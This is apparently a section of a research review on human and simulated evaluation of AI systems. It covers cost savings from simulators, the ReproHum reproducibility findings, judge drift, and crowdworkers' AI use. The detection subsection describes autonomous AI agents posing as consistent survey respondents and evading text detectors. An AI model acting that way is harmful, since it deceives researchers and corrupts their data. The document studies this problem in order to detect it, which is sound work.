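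Measured savings are mostly modest. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, combined automatic metrics with human ratings of summaries and answers and saved 7–13% of the cost. They proved that no other unbiased estimator could do better with the same metric and rating form. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) used simulated trials to save 20–25% of the tests on real robots, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, call the gains in their three applications "real if modest", but recommend the adjustment anyway because it costs little.

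The method works especially poorly for rare events. Chen and colleagues applied it to skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best classifier was fairly good at ranking melanomas above harmless moles, but it only reduced the number of expert diagnoses needed from 1,334 to 1,296. Simulation may save just as little testing with people when a developer wants to know how often an agent makes a rare and serious mistake with them.

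A simulator can reduce the amount of testing with people needed to compare two agents on the same tasks only if it predicts the difference between the agents. Predicting which tasks are hard, but not which agent handles them better, doesn't reduce that testing at all.

### When the correction comes from elsewhere

The method requires human results from the same population of tasks and users as the simulated results. If the correction comes from a different population, the estimate is wrong by the difference between the two populations' corrections. Adding simulated runs or more people from the wrong population doesn't reduce this error. The confidence interval doesn't account for it, so the estimate can look precise but be far off.

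The dialect groups in *Lost in Simulation* show how large the error can be. A correction based on speakers of Standard American English would add only 0.6 points. Applied to speakers of African American Vernacular English, it would predict a success rate of 50.6%, but the actual rate was 39.4%.

A correction measured on an old agent can fail for a new one in the same way. For example, the new agent may ask more questions, and the simulated users may answer them more patiently than people would. Each new agent therefore needs its own human sample, so the cost still grows with the number of agents, though more slowly. The human results used for the correction must also come from conversations that the team did not use to tune its simulator. Otherwise, the simulator's errors will look too small and the interval will be too narrow.

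*Wrong Together* (2026) examines a different way to save, which is to ask several simulators, keep their estimate where they agree and send the other questions to people. As with panels of LLM judges, agreement can come from a shared bias, so the rule needs testing against human data. The paper accepts a simulated estimate as valid only if

|d| + 1.96 · SE ≤ ε

where d is the measured difference from people, SE is its standard error and ε is the largest acceptable error, fixed in advance. If researchers set ε from the width of the interval, a smaller and vaguer human study would make the simulator easier to approve.

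Meeting this standard can take as many people as a direct test. Suppose the success rate is about 65%, ε is five points and we can run as many simulated conversations as we like. Approving the simulator then takes about 350 human conversations if the measured difference is zero, and about 2,200 if it is three points.

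## Whether a human evaluation can be repeated

Researchers seldom repeat a test with people, because it is expensive and repeating someone else's work has little appeal. A test can be repeated in three ways. Anyone with the individual ratings can recompute the result, as outsiders can with the votes that Arena publishes. The same team can run the test again, as Siu and colleagues did when they returned to Hanabi with 241 people and again found that players rated Other-Play low. Or a new team can follow the original procedure with new participants. Only this third way can show that a result is reproducible. Recomputing can expose an arithmetic error, but it can't show whether other people would have given similar ratings, and a team that repeats its own test may repeat its mistakes.

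### From 177 papers to six experiments

ReproHum, a project led by researchers in Dublin and Aberdeen with about 20 partner laboratories, aimed to learn what makes human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP) reproducible. It planned to choose published experiments and have several laboratories repeat each one. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that few experiments were left to choose from.

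| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search of a leading conference and journal, 2018–2022 | 177 |
| Suitable and affordable | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough to continue | 20 |
| All the necessary details known for at least one experiment | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for someone to repeat the evaluation. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and even the type of participant was unclear in 37. The most common reason authors couldn't provide more information was that they had left the position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some companies withheld information for business reasons. Fifteen papers, 13% of the 116, remained at the end.

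*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports flaws in all six experiments the team selected. In one, a mistyped file name would have shown raters one system's texts twice and another's never, although the original researchers said this error entered the script after the experiment. In another, the analysis program kept only the last error in each sentence, so a sentence with three errors counted as having one. One paper reported 50 input texts for each of two conditions when there had been 25. Repeating such an experiment exactly would repeat its flaw, so the project began correcting and standardising experiments before sending each one to two laboratories.

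ReproHum excluded evaluations that needed doctors or other rare specialists, and any that would cost more than $2,000 in pay. Its results therefore come from cheap tests in which people judged finished outputs. They provide little evidence about whether the medical trial or live tests of customer-service agents can be repeated, since those have more parts that can change.

### A measure of agreement between runs

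ReproHum's main measure is a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples, CV\*. *RecourseBench* (2026), which uses it for a different kind of benchmark, gives the formula:

CV\* = (1 + 1/(4n)) · s\* / |m|

Here n is the number of runs, m is the average of their results, and s\* is the standard deviation of those results, corrected for bias. ReproHum multiplies the answer by 100. With two runs, s\* is 0.886 times the difference between the results and the first factor is 1.125, so CV\* is almost exactly the difference as a percentage of the average.

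Suppose one team finds errors in 16% of a system's texts and another finds them in 57%. The gap is 41 percentage points and the average is 36.5%, which gives a CV\* of 112. ReproHum calls values up to about 10 good, values between about 10 and about 30 medium, and higher values poor.

CV\* depends partly on how results are expressed. If both teams had reported the share of texts *without* errors, 84% and 43%, the same ratings would have given a CV\* of 64. Because CV\* divides by the average, it also makes results near zero look unstable. A scale that starts at 1 has to be shifted to start at 0, or the same gap would look smaller.

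CV\* compares scores, but readers usually want to know which system was better. ReproHum therefore also counts how many pairs of systems stay in the same order. In one experiment, people rated from 1 to 5 how readable questions and answers about children's stories were. Three sources of questions scored 4.71, 4.08 and 4.95 in the original and 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38 in the repeat. The new raters gave all three lower scores, and the average CV\* was 26, but the order didn't change.

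### What the repeats found

Teams reported their repeats through a yearly exercise called ReproNLP. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) summarises eight repeats of six evaluations.

| What people judged | Evaluators in each repeat | Average CV\* | Pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
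| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a restyled sentence keeps the meaning | 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

In five of the eight repeats, every pair of systems kept its original order. In the repeat for restyled sentences, fewer than half the pairs did, which is no better than ranking the systems at random. The system that scored highest in the original came last. The original paper showed its scores only in a bar chart, so the new team had to estimate them by counting pixels.

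From 2023 to 2025, ReproNLP collected 26 such sets of evaluations. By the project's own bands, 8 had good agreement, 13 medium and 5 poor. That is better than the state of the published record would suggest, but these experiments came from authors who had kept their files and answered their email, so agreement may be worse for the rest.

Agreement tended to be better when more people took part. Of the 14 evaluations with seven or more evaluators, 13 had a CV\* under 23. Comparing outputs also gave somewhat more consistent results than rating them one at a time (an average CV\* of 16, against 23). The two worst values, 150 and 85, both came from asking people to count things, such as facts in a text that contradicted the data. This is probably partly because CV\* exaggerates differences between results near zero. In the same study, counts of *supported* facts had a CV\* of only 12, and contradicted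 facts were probably much rarer. If one team finds 0.2 contradictions per text and another finds 0.5, the CV\* is about 85, although the difference is only 0.3 contradictions per text.

When repeat evaluations disagreed with the original, Belz and colleagues (2025) had LLMs do the same rating task and checked which group of evaluators the LLM ratings agreed with. For the scientific definitions, the LLMs ranked the three systems in the same order as the original evaluation. The researchers take this as a sign that the original result is more likely to be right, and add that the new evaluators may have been an unusual pair. This is weak evidence, because LLM judges can share a standard that most people don't use.

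The 2025 edition is probably the last. Nobody outside the project's partner laboratories took part in it.

### What changes between two runs

In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why identical experiments can produce different results: different samples of items or evaluators, and poor practice. Evaluators can make a large difference. In the evaluation of scientific definitions, one system's error rate went from 16% to 57% between runs. Even if each team had drawn its own 100 definitions, chance differences between the samples would explain a gap of only about 12 points. The rest must come from the two evaluators in each run, or from how they understood "error". Adding definitions would not have helped, because each run had only two evaluators.

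The procedure changes as well, even when everyone tries to keep it the same. In its first round, ReproHum tried to settle every unclear detail with the original authors. It later decided this was impossible and had the laboratories agree on a sensible substitute, because it reasoned that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite small differences.

Some conditions can't be restored. Since Mechanical Turk closed, nobody can repeat GuessWhich with the same pool of workers. METR could hardly rerun its first trial either, because many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI.

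### When the judges' standards move

Judges can also change their minds. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. In each wave, a researcher saw six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, and nobody had told the participants that it would return.

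Between the waves, the team used the first ratings to tune the program that chose which AI ideas to show. The AI ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher, which looks like a modest success. But the unchanged idea had gone up by 0.44 points. Subtracting that drift gives

(A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁) = 0.29 − 0.44 = −0.15

where A is the average rating of the AI ideas, C is that of the control idea, and the numbers mark the waves. From unrounded ratings the study gets −0.156, so the apparent gain disappears.

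The correction is itself uncertain. The 95% interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general drift. The interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the real gain could be larger than the 0.29 first observed. The study therefore neither shows an improvement nor rules one out.

The AI ideas offer a second check. On average, 2.78 of the six appeared in both waves, and the average score of the rest rose by 0.57 points. For the overall rise to be 0.29, the repeated AI ideas must have stayed roughly level. Perhaps only the published idea drifted, in which case subtracting its rise was a mistake. But the tuned program favoured ideas that had scored well the first time, and some of those scores were probably too generous, which could have hidden a similar rise in the repeated AI ideas. Using several control ideas, including some written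 by the AI and chosen before anyone had rated them, would help to tell these explanations apart.

Individual ratings moved much more than the average did. By the study's estimate, one person's score for an idea must change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone can be confident that their opinion has changed.

### Participants who use AI

Repeating a human evaluation with new participants assumes that people, rather than AI, write the answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded how 250 participants typed, pasted and switched between windows. They suspected AI help in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm who had used it.

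*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured ChatGPT use directly by matching the chat histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with their records of 712,930 submissions to studies. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of the submissions, and the rate hadn't risen in over three years. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The study also reports that 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a submission at least once, but this figure is less reliable. Workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so even a rare error by the program that classified the chats could wrongly count someone as having used ChatGPT for a submission.

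The 1% could be too low, because most of the donors also used other AI services that the study had no data on. But all the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, so it could also be too high for Prolific as a whole. It is an average over all kinds of work, and evaluators may use AI much more in a study that asks for long written answers. In a study with five evaluators, one who uses AI supplies a fifth of the data.

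Workers risked little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the others. They approved all 60 of the assisted submissions for which the instructions had visibly forbidden AI.

A program can also replace the participant entirely. Westwood built an autonomous AI respondent and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human, according to the abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this overstates the danger by treating separate risks as one. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The threat seems mostly potential so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents made up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. Prolific employees also helped write that study,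 but an outside researcher quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* called it rigorous. The researcher considered organised human fraud part of a broader problem.

### What detection can do

Records of participants' behaviour seem to detect AI use better than reading their answers does. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting a fairly reliable sign of AI use, but it misses people who retype an answer from a phone. Researchers also can't tell from the text whether a chatbot wrote an answer or only corrected the grammar. About half of the assisted submissions in the ChatGPT histories involved ratings, choices or exact answers, and Prolific's detector checks only open-ended questions.

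Blocking AI use can backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the data fell.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested text detectors on three real surveys. The detectors easily caught answers that a model had written without disguise, but did little better than guessing against agents that played a whole person with a consistent background. Those agents still left patterns across their answers, and combining several of these patterns helped to detect them, though an agent can be instructed to avoid any one pattern.

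Detectors can also be unreliable when AI use is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 submissions involve AI, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of honest ones. It will flag 90 assisted submissions and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the flagged submissions will be honest. Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, a platform that combines weak signals about the same person over many studies has a better chance of identifying them than a researcher who sees one answer.

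### Simulated users and judges that disappear

Replacing people with an LLM removes their changes of mood, but the LLM may become unavailable. The original τ-bench study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among other models, but Anthropic had retired that model by the time models were chosen for *Lost in Simulation*. Having to switch simulators can affect the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, using a different simulated customer moved one agent's score by up to nine points.

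A provider can also change a model without renaming it. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) says that its human evaluation can't be repeated exactly, partly because the provider revises the model without disclosing the changes. *What Limits Us?* (2026), which categorizes the limitations that NLP papers report, includes the same warning from a paper that used GPT-4.

A team can keep a model partner the same across tests by choosing a model with downloadable weights and archiving them with the instructions, sampling settings and software that runs the model. Every later agent is then tested with the same partner, so a change in the score comes from the agent or from chance. The hidden Hanabi proxies offer the same stability as long as someone keeps their server running.

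But an archived simulated customer from 2024 won't change as real customers learn how to talk to chatbots, and developers may tune their agents to its habits. An archived judge can also become outdated. GenEval's unchanged detector, for example, began rejecting good pictures in a newer style. Someone still has to compare the archived partner or judge with people from time to time. When a replacement is unavoidable, running the old and new versions on the same agents would at least show how far the scores shift.

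### Practices that the evidence supports

A team that pre-registers its analysis rules can't choose them later to suit the result. Thomson and colleagues (2024) found a paper that discarded ratings too far from the median, using a limit about a third of the usual one. In their anonymised example, four people rate a sentence 1, 1, 2 and 0. The strict rule removes the 2 and the 0, so the two remaining ratings agree perfectly, while the usual rule would have kept all four. Pre-registration won't reveal a mistyped file name, so they also recommend running a pilot and having a second person check the code.

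A repeated evaluation can include a control in every wave. When people rate outputs, the control is a set of old outputs shown again, including some of the same kind as the new ones. In a live test, the control can be an unchanged agent. If each wave assigns participants at random to the old agent or the new one, a change in the participants affects the results for both.

**Transcripts and individual ratings.** Thomson and colleagues (2024) discovered the discarded ratings only because they had the raw data and couldn't reproduce the published figures. They also cite a check of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which found flaws in 44% of trials when individual patient data was available and in 2% when it wasn't. Editors may have asked for the data when a trial already looked suspicious, but the gap still suggests that many flaws go unseen when the data isn't available.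 Teams have to remove names and worker IDs before publishing transcripts or ratings, which one of the ReproHum papers failed to do. Medical conversations may be too personal to publish even then.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 recent NLP papers for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat the human evaluation, such as the instructions and the pay. The median paper gave seven. None included an advance calculation of how many ratings were needed, and 29% gave no information about who the raters were. Otani and colleagues found similar gaps in the image papers they surveyed.

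Asking for these details may not be enough. NLP conferences introduced a checklist in 2022. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to examine 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from before and after its introduction. Reporting had been improving since 2018, and they found no clear jump when the checklist was introduced. Only 18.7% of the tasks came with any information about the raters' training, and 34.1% came with the guidelines the raters were given. Papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less than papers that used them to build a dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want similar details when an LLM does the rating, including the exact version, the prompts and the sampling settings.
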